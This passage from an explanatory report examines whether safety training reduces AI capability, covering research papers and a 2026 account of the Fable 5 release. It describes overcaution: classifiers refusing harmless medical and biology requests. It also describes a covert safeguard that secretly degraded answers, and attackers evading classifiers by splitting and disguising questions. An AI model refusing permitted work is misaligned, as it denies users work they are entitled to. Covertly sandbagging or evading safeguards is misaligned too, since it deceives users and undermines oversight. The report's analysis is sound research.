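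Five days later, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) posted *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which seemed to prove the users right. The researchers, from Stanford and Berkeley, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, both of which OpenAI still offered to developers. They asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told it to think step by step. The March version was right 97.6 percent of the time and the June version 2.4 percent.

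The next day, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) explained most of this drop in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would score 100 percent and one that always answered "not prime" would score zero, though neither could do any arithmetic. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried numbers that weren't prime, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime." In their view, the model had been guessing in both versions, and OpenAI's changes had altered its usual guess.

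Chen and his colleagues later revised the test to include 500 numbers that weren't prime. The March version now scored 84 percent, so it had been doing more than guessing, while the June version scored 51 percent, about what guessing would get. The drop remained but was smaller than it had first appeared. The June version did worse partly because it had largely stopped following the instruction to think step by step. That is a real loss for the user, but it doesn't show that the June version couldn't have worked through the problem if something had prompted it to.

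The programming result had a simpler explanation, a change in formatting. The researchers gave each version 50 easy problems and counted how many answers ran exactly as written. The share fell from 52 percent in March to 10 percent in June because the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code. These marks make code easier to read in a chat window but stop it from running unless someone removes them. With the marks removed, the June version did better than the March one.

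Only one of the tests was directly about safety. The researchers asked 100 sensitive questions, and the share that GPT-4 answered fell from 21 percent in March to 5 percent in June. The June version also gave shorter explanations when it refused. These results show that GPT-4 had become more cautious, but not that the caution was linked to its poorer results on prime numbers. OpenAI didn't disclose what it had changed between the two versions, so nobody outside the company could test that link.

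Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argued that a change in behavior isn't the same as a loss of capability. But they took the complaints seriously, because people had built software and working habits around the March version. A program that ran GPT-4's code directly stopped working in June, even though the code itself had improved.

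## Whether the cost is unavoidable

A drop in a model's score after safety training shows the effect of one method on one model. Proving that safety itself limits intelligence would require showing that every possible safety method reduces capability. Some theorists have tried to prove this mathematically, while engineers have looked for methods that reduce capability less.

### Robust image classifiers

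*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* traces the idea of a trade-off between safety and performance to image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. An attacker can fool an ordinary classifier by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. In adversarial training, engineers create such altered pictures and train the classifier to label them correctly. This made classifiers harder to fool but less accurate.

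Such a loss can be unavoidable. Suppose a program has two clues for telling cats from dogs. The animal's outline gives the right answer 95 percent of the time, and small changes to the picture can't alter it. A faint pattern in the fur is right 99 percent of the time, but an attacker can reverse it. A program that relies on the fur scores 99 percent on ordinary pictures and zero under attack, while one that relies on the outline scores 95 percent on both. The robust program is 4 points less accurate on ordinary pictures, and no training method can recover those points and keep it robust, because an attacker can exploit any use of the fur pattern.

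The loss of accuracy depends on how reliable the clues are, though. If the outline were also right 99 percent of the time, a program could be robust without losing accuracy. People easily recognize the animals in altered pictures, which suggests that real pictures contain reliable clues that the programs had not learned to use. The comparison with chatbots is also inexact, because a robust classifier does the same job under harder conditions, whereas a chatbot that refuses a request declines part of the job.

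### "The Alignment Trap"

A much broader claim comes from Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*. Yao offers five mathematical arguments that safe, highly capable AI is impossible, including one that training for capability is "actively hostile to safety". They rest on four assumptions:

- The system is flexible enough to give any pattern of yes-or-no answers to a set of inputs.
- It counts as safe only if someone has proved that it won't cause a catastrophe on any input.
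- A higher error rate never means a lower risk.
- As systems become more powerful, people tolerate less risk, until the acceptable error rate approaches zero.

The second assumption requires infallibility, and Turing had already said that an infallible machine couldn't also be intelligent. But Yao also claims that the results hold when people accept a small rate of error, and that claim would matter much more if true.

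Yao starts with the paradox that people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for good behavior, but would need the full list to produce the examples that teach those rules. But people can produce the examples without the full list. A person can label one message as a threat and another as a joke without being able to write a rule that separates all threats from all jokes, and a program can learn from those labels.

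The argument about training concerns gradients, which show how a small change to each of a model's parameters would affect its performance. Yao claims that in highly capable models, the changes that improve capability generally reduce safety. Yao's reason is that capability comes from broad patterns, whereas safety depends on sharp, arbitrary exceptions that training smooths away. Yao gives no derivation beyond this, so the conclusion is really a premise. It is also doubtful, because capable models need exceptions too. Better models are better at handling irregular verbs in English and odd special cases in programming languages.

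Yao also argues that safe behavior is too rare to find. A system that can accept or refuse each of four requests has 16 possible policies. Yao assumes that only one policy is safe, such as refusing everything, so the safe share is 1 in 16 and halves with each added request. But if only one of the four requests is dangerous, eight of the 16 policies are safe, and one of those eight accepts every harmless request. Safe policies would still be rare in a system with thousands of dangerous requests. Policies that get thousands of sums right are also rare, yet training finds them because it doesn't pick policies at random.

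Yao also tries to prove that the safe settings of a neural network's parameters have zero volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has zero area. Yao defines a safety margin, requires it to be at least some fixed amount, and notes that it changes continuously with the parameters. But because of that continuity, a network that exceeds the required margin is surrounded by other safe networks, which together have positive volume. For example, if the required margin is 1 and a network has a margin of 1.5, every sufficiently small change to its parameters keeps the margin above 1.

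Another theorem states that training almost never reaches the safe set. This nearly restates one of the theorem's axioms, that almost every training path that starts outside the safe set stays outside it.

The extension to small error rates fails because the proof treats policies with an error rate of at most, say, 5 percent as a subset of those with at most 1 percent, when the reverse is true. Yao's simulation also contradicts the result. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 0.372 percent met the safety threshold of a 1 percent hazard rate, so picking at random would turn up a safe one after about 270 attempts on average.

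The best of the five arguments is about the difficulty of checking that a policy is safe. Yao shows how to turn any logical formula into a policy that is safe only if the formula is true in every case. A fast method for proving any policy safe would therefore solve a class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. This shows that some policies are very hard to check, but designers can choose ones that are easier. For example, if a program has no access to a bank account, nobody needs to examine every possible input to know that it can't empty the account.

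Testing can help when the standard is looser. If a system passes 3,000 random tests without a failure, its failure rate on similar cases is probably below 1 in 1,000. Yao replies that a capable system may seek out the rare cases where its safeguards fail, so random tests would make it seem safer than it is. That is a serious concern about trusting powerful systems, but it doesn't show that making them safer makes them less capable.

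### Keeping safety updates away from general skills

There is no proof that every safety method reduces capability, so the question is how small engineers can make the loss. Guanglong Sun and colleagues attributed part of the alignment tax to interference between safety training and general skills, and they developed a way to reduce that interference.

Training works by lowering a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss shows how fast it rises as each parameter increases, so the training program moves the parameters the opposite way. The team's method adds a few steps:

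1. Use small sets of ordinary examples to find the gradients for general skills, such as helpfulness and truthfulness.
2. Find the gradient for the safety examples.
3. Subtract the part of the safety gradient that lies along the general-skill gradients.
4. Update the model with what remains, and recalculate the general-skill gradients every few updates.

Take an invented model with only two parameters. Let the general-skill gradient be g = (4, 3) and the safety gradient be s = (1, −3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding them gives 4 − 9 = −5. The negative result means that an ordinary safety update would make general skills worse. The corrected gradient is

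$$s - \frac{s \cdot g}{g \cdot g}\,g = (1,-3) - \frac{-5}{25}(4,3) = (1.8,\,-2.4).$$

With a step size of 0.01, the two kinds of update have these effects:

| Update | Change in the two parameters | Change in safety loss | Change in general loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.010, +0.030 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Corrected | −0.018, +0.024 | −0.09 | 0 |

The gradients in this example conflict, as Yao says they generally do, but the corrected update still keeps 90 percent of the safety improvement and does no harm to general skills. The subtraction leaves nothing only when the whole safety gradient lies along the protected ones, as it would if s were (−4, −3). A real model has billions of parameters, which leaves far more directions to choose from.

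The calculation is exact only for very small steps, because the loss doesn't change linearly with the parameters. The method also protects only the skills the engineers chose to measure. When Guanglong Sun's team protected helpfulness alone, a Qwen model still lost much of its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Protecting truthfulness alone restored most of that accuracy, but the model became worse at following instructions.

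The team tried the method on two finished assistants, using 10,000 safety examples. The table shows the results after supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Llama 8B before | Ordinary training | Corrected | Qwen 7B before | Ordinary training | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (safety) | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
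| WildChat (safety) | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

The correction removed nearly all of Qwen's 12-point loss in following instructions and left its safety scores about the same, although its MMLU score fell slightly further. Llama lost 10 points on following instructions instead of 24, but it ended up less safe than with ordinary training, so some of its better performance may come from weaker safety training.

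The paper's headline figures, average gains of 43 percent for Qwen and 33 percent for Llama, are less informative because they average the percentage changes on ten tests. Llama's rise on SimpleQA from 1.9 to 3.3, for example, counts as a gain of 73 percent. The method also takes longer than ordinary fine-tuning. In one comparison, it took 2 hours 56 minutes, while ordinary fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes. Mixing in general training data, an older remedy, took more than four hours.

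### Rewriting the safety lessons

Xie and colleagues, who found large losses in reasoning models, attributed them to training examples written in a style unlike the model's own. Their remedy keeps the training method the same but has the model rewrite the examples before learning from them, rephrasing the reasoning and the final answer separately. The researchers use the original text wherever a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it.

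| Model and lessons | Reasoning before | With original lessons | With rewritten lessons | Safety with original lessons | Safety with rewritten lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| 7B, STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| 7B, R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| 32B, DirectRefusal | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 97.0 | 93.9 |

Rewriting recovered about three-quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal in the smaller model, but only a fifth of the loss from STAR-1. The STAR-1 lessons already contained careful reasoning, so their style may have been less of a problem.

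The best result came from combining the rewritten lessons with a cheaper form of training, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The 7B model's average safety score rose from 38.3 to 98.7 percent, and its reasoning score rose from 57.8 to 59.2. The gain in reasoning may be chance, but there was no sign of a loss. (The same cheap training with the original lessons left the safety scores exactly where they had started, so it isn't a useful comparison.)

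Such a small change may be enough because the model already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. *EvalSafetyGap* describes studies that traced refusals to localized components in certain model families.

### Rewards for good answers

Developers can also train a model on its own attempts, without giving it answers to imitate. Yichen Sun and colleagues did this in SAVeR², the method that left average general scores almost unchanged in three reasoning models. They first use 100 example answers to teach the model to think about safety before it responds. They then choose problems of medium difficulty, since a model learns little from problems it always solves. In the main stage, the model answers a mixture of harmful requests and ordinary problems, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely.

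A program can check a math answer against the known solution and run the model's code to see whether it works. The paper also calls its safety rewards "verifiable", but they have no such exact check and depend on the judgment of another language model, GPT-4o. It assesses whether the reasoning recognizes the danger, whether the response contains harmful material, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether a refusal offers useful advice.

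The method also corrects conflicting gradients, but only when a safety update would harm reasoning. It leaves updates that would help both safety and reasoning unchanged. In the two-parameter example, a safety gradient of (1, 2) would also improve general skills. Guanglong Sun's method would remove that shared benefit, while Yichen Sun's would keep it.

The SAVeR² paper gives an upper limit on the reasoning performance that this procedure can cost:

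$$\text{loss} \le \frac{L}{2}\sum_t \eta_t^2\,\lVert d_t\rVert^2.$$

Here η is the size of each training step, d is its direction, and L measures how sharply the performance surface curves. If engineers halve the step size and take twice as many steps, the limit falls by about half. But the limit still isn't zero, and calculating how large the loss could be requires a value for L.

The 7B model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8 percent. Its score on the MATH-500 competition problems rose slightly, from 92.8 to 93.1, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7. Leaving out the gradient correction lowered the final scores to 90.6 on math and 32.5 on programming, so the correction seems to help a little. Leaving out the ordinary problems lowered them to 90.6 and 30.1.

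A model can keep its math scores after safety training and still refuse far more harmless requests. In three tests for over-refusal, which deliberately use harmless requests that look dangerous, the model refused 4.7 percent of them before safety training and 47.7 percent afterward. Adding harmless requests to the training reduced this to 22.3 percent but lowered safety by about 3 points.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

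Before post-training, developers can also remove dangerous material from the text a model first learns from. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some with and some without text that might help someone make a biological weapon.

The team first searched every document for terms such as "pathogen". More than 90 percent of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further attention. They removed the rest, 8.4 percent of the total, from the main body of training text. For the higher-quality text used in the final stage, they tried both removing every flagged document and using a small classifier to keep those it classified as harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent as much computing as training the model.

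It was hard to measure what the filtered models had failed to learn, because someone who always picks the longest answer scores 46 percent on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options together, on which the filtered models did no better than chance. Yet they found no loss in common sense, reading or the 53 MMLU subjects outside biology.

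The filtering was also hard to undo. Even after the team trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been removed, they were still more resistant to learning it than models with other safeguards. Removing the refusals from such a model, as Hartford does, would expose little dangerous knowledge.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. This is a weakness in the safeguard, because a search tool could put it there. It also suggests that filtering removed facts without damaging the models' ability to read and reason about them.

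Filtering does disadvantage people who need those facts. The researchers left virology and medical genetics out of their test of harmless biology because those subjects overlap heavily with the removed material. A vaccine researcher would probably find the filtered model less useful. If knowledge of dangerous viruses counts as part of intelligence, this method reduces intelligence by design. But the loss stayed close to the removed material, contrary to the idea that any limit on a mind weakens all of it.

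Filtering training data lowered performance on the removed subject more in larger models when Rathi and Radford tested models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow kinds of behavior, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report also lists drawbacks: filters are expensive at full scale, make mistakes and can lower the quality of the remaining data.

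Several newer proposals would keep the knowledge available to people with a good reason to use it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. The developer could make the complete model by training the filtered one on the missing material, instead of starting from scratch. The method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) stores dangerous knowledge in a separate group of parameters, which developers can delete to produce a safe copy. The models in that study were too small to test for dangerous abilities, so its only evidence is how well they predicted text.

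*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a single model that keeps the knowledge but uses it only after a hidden marker that the operator controls. Such a model can remain just as capable for trusted users, but anyone who bypasses the marker also gets access to the knowledge.

### Adding stories about well-behaved AI

A safety measure can also add training material without removing any. *Alignment Pretraining* used millions of synthetic documents in which AI systems face a temptation, such as avoiding a shutdown, and choose to behave well. These documents made up about 1 percent of the training text for a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

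The team then gave the model short scenarios with a good option and a bad one. It chose the bad option 45 percent of the time without the extra documents and 9 percent with them. On scenarios from sources that the documents hadn't covered, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent. Removing text about AI from the training data lowered the rate on the first set of scenarios only from 45 to 31 percent. A model that makes the right choice in these simple scenarios might still behave badly as an agent.

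The effect on general skills was small but not negligible. The table gives scores after post-training, in percent.

| Training text | MMLU | Physical common sense | Grade-school math | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 53 | 66 | 35 | 49 |
| Text about AI removed | 53 | 65 | 35 | 48 |
| Good examples added throughout | 51 | 55 | 30 | 45 |
| Good examples added in roughly the last tenth | 47 | 58 | 37 | 47 |
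| Good examples added at the very end | 47 | 63 | 36 | 47 |

An 11-point drop in physical common sense is too large to call the safety tax minimal, as the paper does. It is hard to say what caused the drop. Each version took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, so the team trained each one only once and couldn't measure how much scores vary by chance. The original mix of text had also been tuned to do well on several of these tests, so adding anything might have lowered the scores. Training a model with the same amount of synthetic text on an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would help show whether the subject mattered.

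Timing seems to matter. Adding the documents only at the very end lowered scores by an average of 2 points instead of 4. After post-training, the model chose the bad option 15 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when the documents were included throughout.

### When safety scores rise with capability

If safety and capability were always in conflict, the most capable models should do worst on safety tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked this across dozens of models. They combined each model's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then compared the ranking by capability with the ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. These are the results for chat models:

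| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people like | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −37.3% |
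| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other. Several of the safety tests therefore follow general capability as closely as the capability tests do. The researchers worry that companies could train a larger model and advertise its higher safety scores as progress in safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

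The high correlations don't refute the idea that intelligence and safety conflict. A model can recognize the moral considerations in a story and still behave badly, and the more capable models did worse on the tests of sycophancy and of behavior in games. The correlations are also across different models, so they don't show what happens to one model when its developer adds a constraint.

Some tests could be classed as measuring either safety or capability. Ren and colleagues included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because safety researchers use it to study how people could supervise machines that know more than they do. Its correlation with capability was 77.7 percent. Huang and colleagues used the same test to measure how much reasoning ability models lost through safety training. A lower GPQA score could therefore count as a loss of either safety or capability, depending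 on the study.

Later measurements are also mixed. Before Yichen Sun's team gave its three reasoning models any safety training, the larger models had higher general scores and higher average safety scores, which were 31 percent for the smallest model, 44 percent for the middle one and 66 percent for the largest. But the reasoning training that Huang's team examined made a model more capable and less safe. Whether a more capable model is also safer depends partly on how it became more capable.

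## One model with and without safeguards: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic gave Fable 5 extra safety classifiers to make it safe for general release. It limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners, at first a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure companies. Because the two have the same weights, or trained parameters, lost knowledge or damaged reasoning can't explain any difference between their test scores.

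### Refusal and fallback

The classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable 5's answers. Fable 5 did not answer flagged requests. Anthropic (2026) explains in the system card, a document on the model's tests and safeguards, that its apps passed these requests to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and told the user. Developers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface (API) got a refusal with a reason unless they had switched on the fallback.

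Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers too broad, blocking many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that even asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered the fallback.

Anthropic said that fallback happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions and that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in the rest. Waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In Kokotajlo's terms, the company traded some performance competitiveness for date competitiveness.

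### How the scoring rule changes the result

Suppose a model would answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. A classifier blocks 20 of them, including 18 that the model would have got right, and a weaker model gets 16 of those 20 right. The same system then has several possible scores:

| Scoring rule | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier switched off | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| Weaker model answers the blocked questions | 88 of 100 | 88% |
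| Blocked questions count as wrong | 72 of 100 | 72% |
| Blocked questions left out | 72 of 80 | 90% |

Excluding the blocked questions gives the model's true ability here only because it would have done equally well on them. If it would have answered all 20 correctly, excluding them would give a score of 70 out of 80, or 87.5 percent, which is too low.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Fable 5 with the fallback switched on. Opus 4.8 took over on about 8 percent of the tasks in the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, and most of these tasks were science questions. On a separate test of office work, it took over on only 2 percent of tasks. Fable 5 ranked first on both the index and the office work test.

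Another testing firm, Vals AI, published scores for Fable 5 both with fallback and with refusals counted as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the outside tests, reports both sets. On the firm's overall index, Fable 5 scored 75.14 percent with fallback and 74.92 percent with refusals counted as failures. On the science test GPQA Diamond, counting refusals as failures lowered its score from 93.18 to 55.56 percent and its rank from second to 94th.

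If both GPQA scores come from the same run, Opus 4.8's correct answers supplied about 38 points of the higher one, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 38 percent of the questions. It can't have refused more than 44 percent, because it answered 56 percent correctly. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that fallback mainly affected four tests, including GPQA and the programming test Terminal-Bench 2.1. Presumably few tasks in the overall index set off the classifiers.

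The third test, Agents' Last Exam, consists of long professional tasks from 55 industries. Its evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks, and Opus 4.8 then did some or all of the work on those.

| Tasks | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handled by Fable 5 alone | 22.8% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| Diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% | – | – |
| All tasks | 22.0% | 24.0% | – |

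The 5-point difference between Fable 5's first two scores isn't a clean measure of what the classifiers cost. The classifiers picked out particular subjects, and those tasks may have been harder or easier than the others for any model. GPT-5.5's results offer a rough check. Its score was almost the same with and without the diverted tasks, so they were probably about as hard for it as the rest, and some of Fable 5's drop may be a real cost. (The published figures don't fit together exactly. If 35 percent of tasks had been diverted, Fable 5's overall score would be 21.0 percent, so the evaluators may have counted refusals and diversions differently.)

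A better comparison would give Mythos 5 the diverted tasks, but outside testers had no access to it. The classifiers also did not flag everything related to security as dangerous. The security company Endor Labs gave 200 security-related coding tasks to Fable 5 and recorded no blocks.

### Medical questions

The largest effects were in medicine. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, July 2026) tested Fable 5 on eight sets of questions, using the API without fallback, and tracked refusals separately. The table shows results for three of the written tests, in percent. The last two columns give scores on all questions for the other models, which refused almost none.

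| Test | Fable 5 refused | Fable 5, refusals count as wrong | Fable 5, answered questions only | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exams) | 17.4 | 79.7 | 96.6 | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 20.0 | 65.0 | 81.3 | 75.2 | 71.7 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams) | 12.4 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 52.7 | 54.6 |

When refusals are counted as wrong, Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model, scores lower than its predecessor on basic medicine. Okonkwo and colleagues attribute the gap to refusals rather than less knowledge. On the specialist exams, Fable 5 led even with its refusals counted as wrong.

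Their further claim, that Fable 5 matches or beats every other model on the questions it answers, is less well supported for MedQA because it compares Fable 5's score on 1,051 answered questions with the other models' scores on all 1,273. The refused questions weren't especially hard. Of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, all three rival models answered 215 correctly. These figures imply that Opus 4.8's score on the 1,051 questions is between about 94 and 98 percent, so it could be higher or lower than Fable 5's 96.6 percent.

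The most extreme result came from RareBench, in which models suggest likely diagnoses from a list of a patient's symptoms. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases, while the other models refused none. When Okonkwo and colleagues used a plainer prompt that didn't describe the model as a clinical assistant, Fable 5 still refused 91 percent of those cases. Many involved inherited metabolic disorders in children, which have little to do with biological weapons.

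The researchers were puzzled that the refused requests never fell back to Opus 4.8, and wondered whether the refusals came from an undocumented safeguard. The API's default setting explains the missing fallback, but not why the classifiers flagged one case of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, and allowed two others from the same source.

### Tests for over-refusal

Tests for over-refusal include questions such as how to kill a computer process. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections. Scores on the classic over-refusal collections were close to the best possible, so those tests can show little difference between models.

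Specialist requests can give very different results. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on prompts about biological research. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7 percent of the harmless ones and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7 percent, though there were only 12 such prompts, each tried five times. Mistral Large 3 refused less than 1 percent of the full set. Its lower rate isn't necessarily better, because some prompts in the full set were not harmless.

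Nous Research has a different test with the same name, where a high score can mean that a model refuses fewer harmless requests or that it gives criminals more help. Scores also depend on the settings. Teknium and colleagues found that Hermes 4 scored about 14 points lower when it didn't reason first.

A test of the model alone can also miss refusals by a classifier. The system card reports that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 very rarely refused harmless requests in areas such as user wellbeing and political bias. In the same month, Fable 5's classifiers blocked most biology questions.

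### What the safeguards cost to run

Anthropic had previously used narrower classifiers, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and had measured their drawbacks in two papers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version raised the refusal rate on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

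Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both costs. Their system works in two stages:

1. A very simple classifier, called a linear probe, reads the numbers that the language model already computes while it writes. This takes almost no extra computing.
2. If the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a separate language model examines it, and the system combines the two judgments.

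In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage. The whole system flagged 0.05 percent of queries, some of which may have been dangerous. It needed 3.5 percent as much computing as the team's version of the earlier system. If that earlier system added about 24 percent to the computing needed to run the model, the new one adds less than 1 percent.

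The new system achieved these savings without weakening protection. People paid to break it found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. Getting around a classifier also makes the model less useful to the attacker. To avoid detection, attackers split a question into pieces and have the model disguise its answer, which makes the task harder. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one such trick and 49 percent with another.

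These results show that a classifier can be precise and use little compute when it covers a narrow subject. Fable 5's classifiers covered whole fields and triggered a fallback in up to 5 percent of sessions. That rate is much higher than 0.05 percent of queries, even allowing for sessions that contain many queries. Users still paid for requests that went to Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder.

Employers can add limits on what an agent may do, and these can reduce performance more than a classifier does. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents, one of them based on Fable 5, with and without typical company security rules. The strictest rules blocked most internet access, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights. Under these rules, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose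 by 16 to 167 percent. Part of the loss was unavoidable because the rules made seven of the 89 tasks impossible. In the other failures, the agents often ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution.

### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 launched with one more restriction, on people developing advanced language models, because Anthropic worried that the model could help them build powerful AI without adequate safeguards. Fable 5 would still answer their requests, but less well and without their knowing, according to the original system card, as quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI.

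The system card listed three possible methods: changing the user's prompt, shifting the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or attaching a small set of extra parameters trained to alter its behavior. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the restriction would have affected at least 30 percent of their requests.

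The objections began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that they came from open-source researchers and from safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Their reasons differed:

- Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, said he could no longer trust the model in his own field. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted the visible filters as consistent and within Anthropic's rights, but called a model that secretly becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned".
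- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy lent support to people who say that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.
- Jeremy Howard of the nonprofit research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while weakening it for everyone else.
- Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, feared that the restriction would hinder scientists who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

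Anthropic reversed its decision on June 10, the day after the release. It apologized and said that flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, as requests about biology did. Willison also quoted the company's explanation for originally hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and wrongly affect fewer people.

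That is an advantage, but the secrecy affected more people than the restriction did. Anyone who got a poor answer about training a model had to wonder whether Fable 5 was incapable or restricted. The secrecy would also have misled testers. They can separate out answers from Opus 4.8 if the system records them, but they can't correct for a change they don't know about. The reversal answered Lambert's main objection, though he wrote that it didn't fully restore his trust. It didn't answer Howard's, because the restriction itself stayed, as The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) pointed out.

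### Withdrawal and return

Anthropic withdrew both models on June 12 for a different reason. That afternoon, the US government ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using them, inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately.

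Anthropic said the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic disagreed with the order, saying that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that recalling models over such narrow failures would stop nearly all new releases. Some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on June 26. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

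Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic warned that it would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The evaluation company Mercor had tested Fable 5 in June and now repeated its tests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives these results, in percent:

| Test | June | July |
|---|---|---|
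| Connecting software systems | 61.33 | 59.33 |
| Finding faults from a running system's records | 69.67 | 50.33 |
| Professional services, such as finance and law | 43.6 | 43.3 |

Mercor attributes the loss to the new classifier. That explanation fits the pattern, since looking for a bug in software resembles looking for a weakness to attack. On the two programming tests combined, Fable 5 scored about 10 points lower than in June but still beat Opus 4.8 by 9.5 points.

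### Narrower safeguards

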